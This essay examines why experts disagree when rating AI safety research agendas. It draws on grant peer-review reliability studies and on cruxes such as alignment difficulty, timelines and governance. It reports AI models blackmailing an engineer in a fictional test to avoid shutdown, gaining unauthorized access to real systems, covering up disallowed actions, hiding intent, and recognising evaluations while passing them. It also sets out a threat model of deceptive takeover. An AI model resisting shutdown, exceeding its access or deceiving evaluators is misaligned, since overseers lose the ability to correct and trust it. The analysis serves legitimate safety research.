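Self-interest is harder to detect because it can produce the same pattern of ratings as a crux. A researcher who has spent six years on interpretability has career and friendship reasons to rate it highly, and he probably also believes that it will work. His ratings will be stable, his colleagues will share them, and beliefs recorded a month earlier will predict them. Conditional ratings help a little, since an expert who rates his own agenda highly even on the assumption that its central premise is false needs to explain why. The funder can also repeat the analysis without ratings from experts who have worked for the applicant, taken its money or competed with it. If the split disappears, conflicts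 of interest probably caused it, although experts with such ties often also know the applicant best. If the split remains, self-interest may still be a cause, because experts can gain from an agenda's success without having any tie to the applicant.

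## What science grant review shows about low agreement

Science funders have collected far more scores than AI safety funders have, and researchers have measured for decades how well reviewers of the same proposal agree. In a much-discussed 2018 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research. Forty-three reviewers scored and wrote critiques of 25 real applications. The university announced the result under the headline *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018). The estimated single-rater reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

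The reviewers also disagreed on how to turn their comments into a score. One might list six weaknesses and still call an application excellent, while another might mark it down heavily for two. Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison's news service that each reviewer was "internally very consistent" and that the inconsistency was between reviewers. If so, part of the disagreement came from lasting differences in standards rather than rater noise. But most reviewers scored only two applications, so this describes reviewers as a group better than any one of them.

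### Discussion within and between panels

At the NIH, three assigned reviewers score each application in advance, a panel discusses the better-scoring half, and every panel member then gives a final score. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, filmed four mock panels to see what effect the discussion has. The panels had 42 experienced reviewers in total and drew on a common pool of 25 cancer research applications.

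Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, summarize the findings for NIH in three figures: 0.084 among individual reviewers, 0.665 within panels after discussion, and −0.052 between panels after discussion. Because these figures compare different groups of people, the change after discussion is easier to see alongside the values from before it.

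| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All assigned reviewers, ignoring panels | 0.084 | not reported |
| Within a panel, average of four | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | −0.052 |

Even these rows aren't directly comparable, because only the better half of the applications received final scores. For the discussed applications alone, agreement before the meetings was −0.224 within panels and −0.012 between them. On that basis, the rise within panels is larger than the table shows, and most of the fall between panels disappears. But for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on NIH's nine-point scale. With so few applications, the safest conclusion is that discussion did not bring the panels closer together.

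One application, given the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. Before the panels met, its assigned reviewers in each of two panels gave it an average score of 3.0, on a scale where 1 is best. In one panel, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised. They then changed it to a 5, one after another. The other panel's reviewers stayed at 3.

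Agreement after a discussion is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Reviewers may converge because a colleague has pointed out a real flaw, or because they don't want to seem lenient. If panels mostly converged on the truth, different panels should also have moved closer to each other, which they did not. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, gave both panels the same 65 applications, and likewise found that discussion did not improve reliability. Social pressure can also affect panel members who were not assigned to review the application. According to Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, these members anchor their scores to the ones the assigned reviewers announce.

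### Why three reviewers are too few

A larger experiment gives a better estimate of how reliable one reviewer's score is. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used reviews by 412 scientists, who each read three of 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal had about 26 reviews, compared with the usual three. The reviews came from a test for bias, so the proposals carried invented applicant names, and the reviewers did not discuss them with each other.

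Forscher and colleagues estimate that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula around gives the figure for one reviewer:

R₁ = Rₙ / (n − (n − 1) × Rₙ)

Single-rater reliability is 0.2 / (3 − 0.4) with three reviewers and 0.5 / (12 − 5.5) with twelve, both about 0.077. At that level, a funder would need 48 reviewers per proposal for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.8.

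Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, with three reviewers giving a reliability of roughly 0.3. They agreed much less about a project's significance, where reaching a reliability of even 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge applicants by counting their papers and past grants, which anyone can do the same way. That would make the scores reliable without making them a good guide to the project. Significance is the closer parallel for a funder comparing AI safety agendas, since the main question is whether the work would matter if it succeeded.

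A reliability of 0.08 means that consistent differences between proposals explained little of the variation in scores. Differences in reviewers' leniency explained some, but most of the variation was specific to how a particular reviewer read a particular proposal. No reviewer scored the same proposal twice, so this last part combines considered opinions with momentary error. The remaining 92% therefore shouldn't all be treated as random.

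### The effect of studying only good proposals

Every project in the Wisconsin experiments eventually won NIH funding, although reviewers sometimes saw an earlier version that NIH had turned down. Erosheva and colleagues object that reliability near zero is unsurprising when all the proposals are good. They analyzed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and 72 from a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Single-rater reliability was 0.34 for the NIH applications and 0.37 for the others, and averaging three reviewers raised it to 0.61 and 0.64. The estimates fell to zero or almost zero when they kept only the best-scoring proposals and these made up less than about 70% of the total.

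Other evidence suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that, when judging whether an application cleared a hypothetical funding bar, two reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

Still, Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration exaggerates the effect, because they used the same scores to pick the best proposals and to compute reliability. Suppose that single-rater reliability is 0.34 across all proposals, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a funder keeps the half with the best three-reviewer averages. Single-rater reliability within that half, computed from the same scores, would be zero. If new reviewers scored those proposals, it would be about 0.24, because the proposals would still differ considerably in quality.

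The Wisconsin reviewers were new in this sense, because NIH had chosen the proposals using other people's scores. Erosheva and colleagues describe the 25 applications as roughly the top 18%. Under the same assumptions, perfectly selecting the best 18% would lower new reviewers' reliability to about 0.10, while selecting on three noisy scores would lower it only to about 0.21. The confidence interval from the 2018 experiment includes 0.10 but not 0.21. The proposals' similar quality probably explains much of the drop from 0.34 to 0.08, but it may not explain all of it.

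The largest recent dataset falls between these extremes. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders.

| Study | Applications | Single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin experiment of 2018 | 25, all eventually funded | 0 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all eventually funded | 0.08 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 at four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 |
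| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | 2,076 of every quality | 0.34 |
| Erosheva and colleagues, biological sciences | 72 of every quality | 0.37 |

Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores for the same application but the lowest reliability of the four, at 0.18, because nearly all of its applications scored about the same. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union fellowship scheme and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, so this agreement may not indicate high reliability either.

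Low agreement is still a problem for funders even when range restriction explains it. Rejecting hopeless applications is easy, but a funder that can support one good proposal in five has to choose among proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart. Erosheva and colleagues reply that reviewers might make finer distinctions if asked, for instance by comparing the finalists directly instead of scoring each one against everything NIH might receive.

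### Whether low agreement is damning

The psychologist Herbert Marsh and colleagues studied reviews for the Australian Research Council and called low agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning" criticism of grant review. They wanted reliabilities of 0.8 or 0.9, as in a good psychological test. For most proposals, the 95% confidence interval around the average score included the funding line, and they concluded that the decisions depended substantially on chance.

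The philosopher Carole Lee, who also worked on the paper with Erosheva, disputes the assumption behind that standard in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). She points out that reliability figures rest on the assumption that every proposal has one true quality, which reviewers detect well or badly. But a funder may deliberately send a proposal to one expert in statistics and another in theory. If the theory is brilliant and the statistics are poor, their scores should differ, and a high correlation would suggest that one of them hadn't done the job.

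Reviewers can also disagree when they apply the same criterion. Lee draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that scientists can share values such as accuracy and still apply them differently, because the definition of a value doesn't determine which facts count most. Two reviewers may both prize novelty while one looks for a new method and the other for a new result. Lee cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which pairs of reviewers rarely raised the same points. They mostly wrote about different parts of the paper and seldom contradicted each other.

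Lee expects the sharpest disagreements when a field has competing approaches and no accepted way to decide between them. Each camp then treats its own approach's successes as the important evidence, so a proposal's score depends on who reads it. She considers such disagreement reasonable during a scientific revolution. She leaves open how much of it is reasonable in settled fields, and she doesn't claim that peer review works well.

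Lee's argument weakens the inference from low reliability to careless reviewers, but it doesn't resolve Marsh's complaint about chance. She discusses a study in which a second set of reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the US National Science Foundation's funding decisions. Hesselberg and colleagues call a process unreliable if different reviewers would probably have reversed its decisions, whatever caused the disagreement. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because reviewers who disagree for good reasons don't need retraining.

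### Evidence for schools of thought

To test directly whether reviewers favour their own school, researchers would need to know which school each reviewer and proposal belongs to. Hesselberg and colleagues could not run this test because their data cover reviewers' age, gender and type of expertise but not their theoretical commitments. Panels whose members were more alike in age or gender disagreed only 1% or 2% less.

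Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' disagreement was larger by about 15% of the average. This suggests that schools of thought contribute to disagreement, since specialists may know of current disputes that generalists haven't heard of. But specialists may also receive the most complicated applications, which would produce the same result even without schools of thought.

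Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, measured as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average for that application. Removing every difference in leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. This isn't evidence against schools, because reviewers from rival schools would score far apart only on the applications their schools dispute. Their disagreement would therefore appear in the 24.1% of variation that belonged to particular applications, or in the 55.2% that the model left unexplained. The researchers attribute most disagreement to ambiguous applications and the variability of human judgment, but acknowledge that their measure can't separate justified from unjustified disagreement.

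Leniency seems to matter more at NIH. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 applications in which reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions. Reviewers can disagree systematically in this way without disputing the science.

If some disputes reflect an insight that only one side has, proposals that divide reviewers might do unusually well later. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) tested this on 227 biomedical projects funded from 2,063 applications. Projects with better average scores later earned more citations. The spread of the scores did not predict citations, and contested projects did not produce more big successes or more failures.

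This is weak evidence against betting on contested proposals, because the most interesting ones are missing from the sample. A rule that funds the best averages rejects a proposal with one enthusiast and several sceptics, so there are no citations to count. Among the funded projects, the spread of scores correlated at 0.80 with the worst score and at only 0.05 with the best, so a "contested" project was usually one that most reviewers liked and at least one didn't. Barnett and colleagues also note that a dispute about methods may mean that a study can't work, whereas in a dispute about goals one reviewer could be right about a large payoff. Their measure of spread combines both kinds of dispute.

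### What funders do about noise

Adding reviewers would improve reliability, but the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, and they averaged three to five. Funders usually rely on panel discussion instead. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

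There is little evidence that training reviewers works. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers combined, and no method that clearly worked. In their own data, disagreement was about 6% lower when one person took greater responsibility for an application. They recommend clearer criteria and worked examples, and expect modest gains. Pier and colleagues suggest having every panel score a few standard applications, which would show whether one panel gives a 3 to an application that another gives a 5.

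Other funders keep the scores but change the decision rule. Barnett and colleagues mention systems that give each panel member a wildcard to fund one application regardless of colleagues' scores. A more radical option is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its small Explorer Grants. Forscher and colleagues find the idea attractive and cite simulations in which random allocation speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked. Simulations depend on assumptions about reviewers, so they are weaker evidence than results from real lotteries. Only chance separates the winners of a lottery from the losers, so a funder can learn from comparing them, but only if it follows both groups.

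A lottery gives equal chances to proposals that reviewers can't rank, and it saves the effort of trying to rank them. It doesn't make the selection more reliable, since a second draw would pick different winners. A lottery makes sense if the remaining differences in score are noise. If they come from camps of reviewers with different views of the field, the design of the lottery matters more, because a shortlist based on average scores drops contested proposals before the draw. Barnett and colleagues describe an alternative that funds whatever reviewers agree is excellent and holds the draw among proposals that only some of them rated highly. Each camp would then win, on average, in proportion to the number of its favourites in the draw, regardless of how likely its view is to be correct.

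### How much of the disagreement is error

The best evidence on this comes from asking reviewers to score the same thing twice. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found no earlier study that had done so with grant reviewers. They had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of two proposals, one outstanding and one with a weakness in its methods, its lead scientist or both. Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again.

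Schmaling and Gallo calculated consistency separately for each summary, so their figures measure how much of the disagreement among reviewers of a single proposal persisted two weeks later. The figure for the outstanding proposal's overall score was 0.61, so about three-fifths of the disagreement was stable. For the flawed proposals, it was 0.53 with a weak scientist, 0.00 with weak methods and 0.62 with both weaknesses. Only 26 to 30 people rescored each flawed version, so these three figures are rough, and the zero may be due to chance. Averaged over all six scores, stability ranged from 0.31 to 0.52.

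Rater noise thus seems to account for around half of the disagreement, or somewhat more. The rest is stable disagreement, which includes differences in leniency, personal standards and any schools of thought, in unknown proportions. The raters read summaries that already listed each proposal's strengths and weaknesses, so they didn't have to find flaws themselves. Reading whole proposals might add to both the noise and the stable disagreement, because a rater could miss a flaw one day and notice it on another, or find one that others had missed.

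Science review is therefore a poor example of pure rater error, although AI safety funders can still learn from it. Three reviewers are too few to rank good proposals, and a panel's consensus can hide how differently another panel would have decided. But a reliability of 0.1 or 0.2 in an AI safety round would not show that its evaluators were guessing, because science reviewers with similar figures hold fairly stable opinions. If Lee is right that camps matter most where a field has no accepted way to choose between approaches, stable opinions should account for a larger share of disagreement in AI safety than in cancer research. Only ratings from AI safety experts can test this prediction.

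## How beliefs about alignment change the value of an agenda

In a field with rival approaches, disagreement about one probability can account for the whole gap between a 9 and a 2, and can reverse the order in which two careful experts rank agendas. Suppose two raters compare three agendas. Agenda P improves present training methods, Agenda Q looks for a new theory of how intelligent systems form goals, and Agenda R trains young researchers who could work on either. The raters agree on what each agenda would be worth if prosaic methods scale, meaning that they keep working on much more capable systems, and on what each would be worth if they don't. They disagree only about the probability that prosaic methods scale, which the optimist puts at 90% and the pessimist at 10%.

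| Agenda | Value if prosaic methods scale | Value if they don't | Optimist's rating | Pessimist's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Q | 1 | 8 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rating is the average of the two values, weighted by the rater's probabilities, so the optimist's rating of P is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1, or 9.1. The optimist ranks P first and Q last, and the pessimist does the reverse. Their ratings correlate at almost exactly −1, although they agree on every number in the two value columns.

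The size of the gap over any agenda follows from a short formula:

gap = difference in probability × (value if the crux is true − value if it is false)

The gap is 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 points, for P and zero for R. A crux therefore divides raters over an agenda only if they disagree about the crux and the agenda's value depends on it. Even then, they may still rank the agendas the same way. P ranks above Q when the probability is above 7/16, or about 44%, so raters who put it at 50% and 90% both rank P first, while raters who put it at 35% and 50% have different favourites.

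Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that in 2019 Open Philanthropy was starting a team to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities. An early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Someone who rejects "soon" has more reason to fund slow theoretical work, and someone who rejects "bad" may see little reason to fund alignment.

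### How hard alignment is

Good behaviour in today's models leaves open how hard alignment will be. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude. He is still very worried about future models.

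Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, explain the reasoning behind this kind of worry. A system may pursue a goal that its developers never intended, because human aims are hard to specify. If the system is also smarter than its developers, it has an incentive to hide that goal until they can no longer interfere. It would then behave just like an aligned system in tests, so passing them would be weak evidence of safety.

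On the opposing view, misalignment is an ordinary defect that developers can diagnose and repair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They attributed the behaviour mainly to a gap in the safety training, rather than to training that had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. In that unfamiliar setting, they think, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

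That diagnosis is reassuring, but it concerns models that weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that aligning superintelligent systems is an unsolved problem.

Some agendas are worth most if alignment is moderately hard, so a yes-or-no crux is too simple for them. The clearest example is training-based alignment, which tries to instil good behaviour through the data and rewards a model learns from. If alignment is easy, companies will manage it without a philanthropist's help. If it is extremely hard, the training will fail. In between, extra work could decide the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

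Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and reasoning in intelligent agents, becomes more valuable the harder alignment is expected to be, because it aims to provide understanding that present methods lack. Policy work aimed at slowing or stopping development also becomes more valuable. If alignment is so hard that no amount of research would finish in time, policy work may be the only one of these agendas with any value.

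### Whether prosaic methods scale

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence for the optimist. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional dilemmas, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data.

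Kutasov and colleagues matched their result from the lookalike dilemmas with a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. They needed only 3 million tokens (the word pieces that models read) of these conversations, compared with 85 million for the lookalike dilemmas. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

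Performance outside the training situation matters more to the scaling crux than the low rates. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, while training on the lookalike dilemmas didn't improve results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas of that kind, almost never blackmails anyone in the test but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

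Kutasov and colleagues also got promising results from training on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment, and the improvement in alignment survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic lists a related finding from the same month that teaching models the content of such a specification improves how they generalize from later alignment training.

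Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions models that directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and others that tried to cover up disallowed actions.

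Some of those incidents happened during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth case, reported by AISI, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic had switched off its cyber safeguards for the tests, but it still blames two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as poor security. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received this training.

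The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training generalizes badly, and they warned that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would act harmfully. Their experiments show that teaching reasons generalizes better than drilling correct behaviour, but the incidents show that it didn't generalize well enough. All this evidence comes from models near today's level of ability, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how well their methods work as models grow.

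Suppose the 2026 evidence, taken together, were twice as likely if prosaic methods scale as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the optimist's probability that they scale would rise from 90% to about 95%, and the pessimist's from 10% to about 18%. The pessimist would still rate Q above P, at 6.7 to 2.6. He would put P first only if the evidence were seven times as likely if the methods scale. For the optimist to switch to Q, it would have to be almost twelve times as likely if they don't. Neither the experiments nor the incidents seem to provide evidence that strong, so two reasonable people could read all of it and keep their rankings.

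The value of evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, also depends on this crux. Evaluations are valuable if training works sometimes and developers need to know when it has failed, but only if models behave the same in tests as elsewhere. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model scored a perfect 0% but had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Someone who expects this problem to grow as models become more capable will rate evaluations lower.

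The same person may rate interpretability higher. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something about the original activity. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey expects such tools to matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier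 model's.

### How much time remains

An agenda can be correct and still finish too late. Suppose the pessimist thinks there is a 25% chance that Agenda Q will produce its theory before the dangerous systems arrive, and that a late theory is worthless if prosaic methods fail. His rating of Q is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 8, or 1.9, the same as his rating of P. His favourite is now R, even though he is no more optimistic about prosaic methods than before.

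In McLean's interviews of 2023 and 2024, several experts said the critical threshold is the point when AI can do AI research. McLean reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having uncontrolled superhuman systems in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

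AI now does much of that research. In a list of complaints about Anthropic that Mowshowitz reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin notes that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. A rater who regards automated research as the threshold can reasonably take the figure as a sign that little time remains.

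The case for more time rests on bottlenecks. Adam Gleave told McLean that developers might run out of training data before language models reached human level. Daniel Filan argued that if Google could hire unlimited graduates, it would soon run out of people to supervise them and would still need humans to build phones and maintain servers. General doubts about language models have held up less well than Filan's point about supervision, which applies to any workforce that grows faster than its managers can check its output.

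Public forecasts have differed enough to reverse a funder's choice. In 2024, McLean cited three, with median dates for human-level AI of 2031, 2032 and 2047. These forecasts are old, but someone who still held the earliest would have about five years until the median date, and someone who held the latest would have about twenty. An agenda that needs ten years would probably finish too late under the earliest forecast and in time under the latest. It still has some value under the earliest, because a median of 2031 leaves half of the probability for later dates.

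Interpretability also includes two agendas that differ in how soon they could help, a difference that a single rating would hide. One aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of technical AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it and classifies it as preparation for the worst case. That makes sense if the danger is a model that passes every other check by deception, but the work may take a long time. The other agenda looks for tools that help with present models, even if they explain only part of how those models work.

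Two leading teams have moved toward the quicker agenda. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now favours work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's stated reasons are that present-day safety work needs interpretability and that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, so this isn't quite a bet on short timelines. A rater with short timelines would still welcome the change, but one who expects twenty more years might worry that nobody will do the slow work.

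### Whether AI can do the alignment research

If AI systems can do alignment research, a short deadline matters less, because they could do many years of work in a few months. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do this research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a target model for about half an hour, and repeated these steps. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

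The best automated methods beat the human ones. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. Starting the AI off with human ideas didn't measurably improve its results. Eight hours is a short time to develop a training method, though, and people with several months might have done better.

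Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks can show whether a fix works. They contrast these failures with problems that have no such test, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research is dangerous in those areas because people may not notice when the AI is wrong. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) likewise says that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to measuring particular failures, is enormously challenging.

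A rater who expects automation to extend to the hard problems should put less money into human teams that fix known failures, since machines already do this well and cheaply. He might value agent foundations more if he thinks AI will soon be able to work through its difficult mathematics, but he might also prefer to wait and buy the same theory later for much less. A sceptic who thinks automation will stop at measurable failures has reason to fund human work on theory now, because he does not expect AI to do it later.

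Both should want more evaluations, because automated researchers need something to measure their progress against. But Kutasov and colleagues point out that if developers train a model directly on the situations in a test, its score can improve while its behaviour elsewhere doesn't, and the developers lose a way to detect the problem. Evaluations kept out of training are therefore worth more than ones that automated researchers are free to optimize against, and a funder who supports evaluations should ask which kind the money will buy.

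### Whether governments can slow development

Krueger gave McLean the pessimist's argument that countries still haven't taken effective coordinated action on climate change, even though scientists have agreed about it for 40 or 50 years. AI would require coordination among the same governments, probably in much less time. Some of McLean's other interviewees thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake, although some also thought the field had been wrong to ignore policy for so long.

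However, in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that the company had argued for a stronger version. This is evidence that legislators will act even in unfavourable conditions. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, and a government that can require this may still be unable to make them stop.

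This disagreement matters more because companies' own promises have also become weaker. Calvin complains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and argues that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. If he is right, a funder can rely partly on competition to improve safety, but if he is wrong and no company will slow down alone, only governments can slow development.

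If governments can act, policy work gains the most value, but other agendas gain too. A treaty that delayed AI development by ten years would give slow research time to produce results, so agent foundations and complete reverse-engineering are more valuable to someone who expects one. Evaluations also gain, because officials need tests to enforce any limit on dangerous systems. Training-based alignment gains less, since companies have commercial reasons to continue it whether or not they slow down.

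A funder who believes that governments can act still has to decide which laws to support. Mowshowitz thinks a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objects that the bill set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Two raters who are equally confident in governments could still disagree about whether a campaign for that bill would do good or harm.

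These cruxes also affect each other. The time remaining depends partly on what governments do, and how much can be done in that time depends partly on automated research. A rater's view of one agenda may therefore depend on four or five probabilities. Only survey evidence can show whether experts who share one of these beliefs tend to share the others.

### Disagreement about what alignment is for

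Even experts who agreed on every factual question would rate some agendas differently, because they want different things from alignment. Jha and colleagues describe three aims. Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend. Under social judiciousness, it is aligned if its use doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, such as polarization or discrimination. Under takeover avoidance, which is the aim behind most of the agendas discussed so far, a future system is aligned if it doesn't pursue goals that lead it to escape human control.

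Work that reduces social harm may also increase the risk of takeover, so raters can disagree about its value. For example, a rater concerned with social harm may give a high score to a project that makes language models state fewer falsehoods, because it would reduce misinformation. A rater concerned with takeover may accept that benefit but still object, because a model that understands the world better may also be better at scheming against its overseers. Similarly, users may prefer a model trained to produce inoffensive written reasoning, but Jha and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) suggesting that such training can teach a model to hide its intent.

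Part of this dispute is factual. Jha and colleagues propose measuring how often work that reduces false statements also increases abilities relevant to scheming. If it almost never does, the second rater could drop his objection. If it often does, the two raters would have to decide how much additional risk of takeover a given reduction in misinformation is worth, which they can't settle by measurement.

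Jha and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is about facts, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover and so researchers who give priority to other aims must find one implausible. But someone might consider a takeover quite possible and still give priority to other aims. Their reason might be a value judgment, that it is more important to spend their money on present injustices, or a factual belief, that nothing they could fund would make a takeover less likely.

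People with the same aim can also disagree about facts. Jha and colleagues discuss facial recognition systems that make more errors on darker-skinned faces. A rater who traces the harm to unrepresentative training data will fund better data. Another who cares just as much about racial justice may consider collecting that data harmful because they expect the police to misuse an accurate system.

Conditional ratings can also help show whether raters have different goals. If two raters assume the same risk of takeover and the same increase in that risk from the project, but still score the project differently, the funder should ask what each is trying to achieve before treating their scores as estimates of the same quantity.

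### When raters share every crux but not their opinion of the team

Now suppose two raters agree about all five cruxes and want the same thing from alignment. Both give prosaic methods a 90% chance of scaling, so both rate Agenda P at 9.1. A team applies for a grant to work on it. The first rater thinks the team has an 80% chance of carrying out its plan, and the second thinks 20%. If a failed project is worth nothing, they rate the grant at 7.3 and 1.8.

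Worldview explains none of this gap, although it is nearly as wide as the gap between the optimist and the pessimist over Q. If these two raters both assume that prosaic methods scale, their scores become 8 and 2, so the gap grows slightly instead of closing as a worldview gap would. Because they disagree about the team's competence, they would probably disagree again if the same people applied to work on evaluations, but they would agree about another team that both trusted to work on P.

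In practice, judgements of competence sometimes depend on worldview. Someone who thinks present methods are a dead end may not be impressed by a team's ten successful papers on them. Raters also demand more skill when they think the problem is harder. Mowshowitz finds fault with some of Anthropic's operations, but says fixing them seems achievable if operational excellence and concern for safety are mainly what the world needs. A rater who thinks the task is far harder could accept all his observations about the company and still judge it inadequate.

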